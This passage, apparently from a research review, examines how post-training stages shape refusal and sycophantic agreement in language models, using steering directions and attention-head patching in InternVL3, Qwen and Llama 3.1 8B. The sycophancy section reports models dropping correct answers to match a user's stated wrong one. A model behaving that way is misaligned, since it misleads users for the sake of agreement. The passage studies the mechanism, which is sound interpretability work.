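Activating this direction increased refusals by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points in all three models under each of seven prompt conditions. Without an instruction, refusals rose by 8.0 points in InternVL3-2B, 4.4 in InternVL3-8B and 5.2 in Qwen. Random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels did not clearly increase refusals. None of the models refused any of 704 requests for image descriptions while the direction was active.

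In Qwen, the added vector was about two-thirds as long as the average difference between refused and answered questions. This makes the result more relevant to ordinary behaviour than experiments that steer a model far outside its natural range. In the two InternVL3 models, the vector was two to three times as long as that difference, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

The experiment suggests that the models already had a direction in their activations that could influence refusal before the extra training. Suresh and colleagues found and tested this direction only in those models and did not measure activations in the versions trained with SFT, DPO, ORPO or SimPO, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training used it.

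Researchers could fill this gap with fairly simple measurements. They could check how far each method moved the model's activations along the original direction, then remove that direction from the trained model. If refusals fell to roughly their level before this training, the training probably strengthened the existing signal. If the model kept refusing, it must be using another mechanism, which training might have created or connected to refusal.

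### How post-training amplified sycophancy

The evidence is better on how post-training changes sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user states a wrong one. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that both used many of the same attention heads to take in the stated opinion, but that these heads had a larger effect in the chat model.

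They first studied the chat model on multiple-choice science questions. They selected questions it answered correctly by itself but got wrong after the user suggested another answer. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run without an opinion into the run with one. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the correct answer minus that of the suggested answer. The head's effect is

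$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{no opinion}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

An effect of 0 means that copying the head's output changed nothing, and 1 means that it completely undid the opinion's influence. For example, if $\Delta$ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and −1 after the copy, the effect is $1/6$, or about 0.17.

Attention heads up to layer 16 carried the opinion to the last token of the prompt, and heads in later layers retrieved the answer. To separate the two groups, Chen and colleagues also swapped the letters of two answers without stating any opinion. The model then chose a different letter for the same correct answer, and only the later heads had a large effect on that change. Replacing the outputs of four of the heads that carried the opinion with their outputs from the run without an opinion reduced the share of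 sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

They then repeated the analysis on the base model, using questions on which both models could be misled:

| Comparison of base and chat models | Opinion heads | Answer-retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between effects in the two models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of chat-model effects against base-model effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
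| Average effect of the ten strongest heads in the base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of the same heads in the chat model | 0.116 | 0.118 |

Changing the heads also affected the base model's answers, which is strong evidence that post-training did not create the mechanism from nothing. Answer retrieval was almost identical in the two models, but the opinion heads had a larger effect after post-training. The reweighting hypothesis predicts this kind of change.

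The size of the increase is less certain. Chen and colleagues picked the ten opinion heads that were strongest in the chat model, which tends to exaggerate how much stronger they are than in the base model. The slope of 1.33 suggests a smaller change than the averages, which differ by more than a factor of two.

The prompts also differed. Both stated the wrong answer plainly, as "The answer is (B)", but only the chat model's prompt used a chat template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat formatting alone can change a model's confidence, so some of the larger effect may come from the format rather than the altered weights. Running the chat model without its template would separate the two.

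The comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't separate the stages of post-training, but its design is useful for studying refusal. Researchers could copy attention head outputs between prompts about familiar and unfamiliar people, in both a base model and its chat model, to see whether post-training had strengthened the heads that carry information about unfamiliarity, the heads that produce a refusal, or both. The base model would again need a prompt that makes refusal a plausible continuation.

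### Which stages of post-training have researchers measured?

No one seems to have published a study that follows known-entity latents or can't-answer features through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in a single model. The available studies cover other signals or compare models from different training runs.

Du and colleagues found that the base model's direction for harm refusal induced far more refusals in the SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B than in the finished chat model. But the two versions came from separate training runs, so preference training may not be the cause of the difference.

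Wang and colleagues found that SFT did the most to reshape the mechanisms behind repetition and sycophancy, while later training mainly adjusted how often the model used them. Refusal might follow the same pattern. However, the results for image questions show that DPO can also greatly change refusal rates in some models.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the least studied stage. Minder and colleagues compared a reasoning model before and after further RL, but the model had already gone through post-training, so their result is weak evidence of how RL affects a model that is first learning to refuse.

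Open projects such as Tülu and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, release checkpoints from several stages of post-training, which allows a better study. At each checkpoint, researchers could measure how well the known-entity latents separate familiar from unfamiliar names, and how much changing those latents within their natural range affects refusals. If the separation stayed the same but the effect on refusals appeared after SFT, then SFT probably connected an existing detector to refusal. If the effect was already present in the base model and only grew, reweighting would be the better explanation.

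The researchers should use the same prompts at every stage and compute the directions separately for each checkpoint, because directions can rotate between checkpoints. They would also need several checkpoints within each stage to tell a gradual increase from a sudden change.

### What happens when a model learns unfamiliar facts?

Fine-tuning could also make a model refuse less. For example, developers might train it to answer questions about people who never appeared in its pretraining data. At first, this training rewards specific answers about people the model doesn't recognise. The model might learn the new facts, but it might also learn to answer even when a name is unfamiliar.

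These possibilities would look different inside the model. In the invented sum for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the conversation format contributes 3 and an unfamiliar name contributes 1, which together exceed the threshold of 2. If training only taught the model about the new people, their names would begin to activate the recognition features, and other unfamiliar names would still lead to refusals. If training instead reduced the conversation format's contribution from 3 to 1, the total for an unfamiliar name would be 2, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so the model would guess about everyone it didn't recognise.

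No one seems to have published measurements of known-entity latents, can't-answer features or refusal directions before and after this kind of training. Meta's factuality stage for Llama 3 doesn't provide the missing evidence, because it wasn't intended to teach new facts.

Researchers could fine-tune a chat model on facts about one group of invented people, then ask it about a second group that never appeared in the training. If the model began to guess about the second group while its latents still marked those names as unfamiliar, training would have weakened the link between detecting an unfamiliar name and refusing to answer. If the known-entity latents became active on those names too, training would have changed the detector itself. A control model trained for equally long on facts it already knew would show whether the change came from the new facts or from training on confident answers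 in general.
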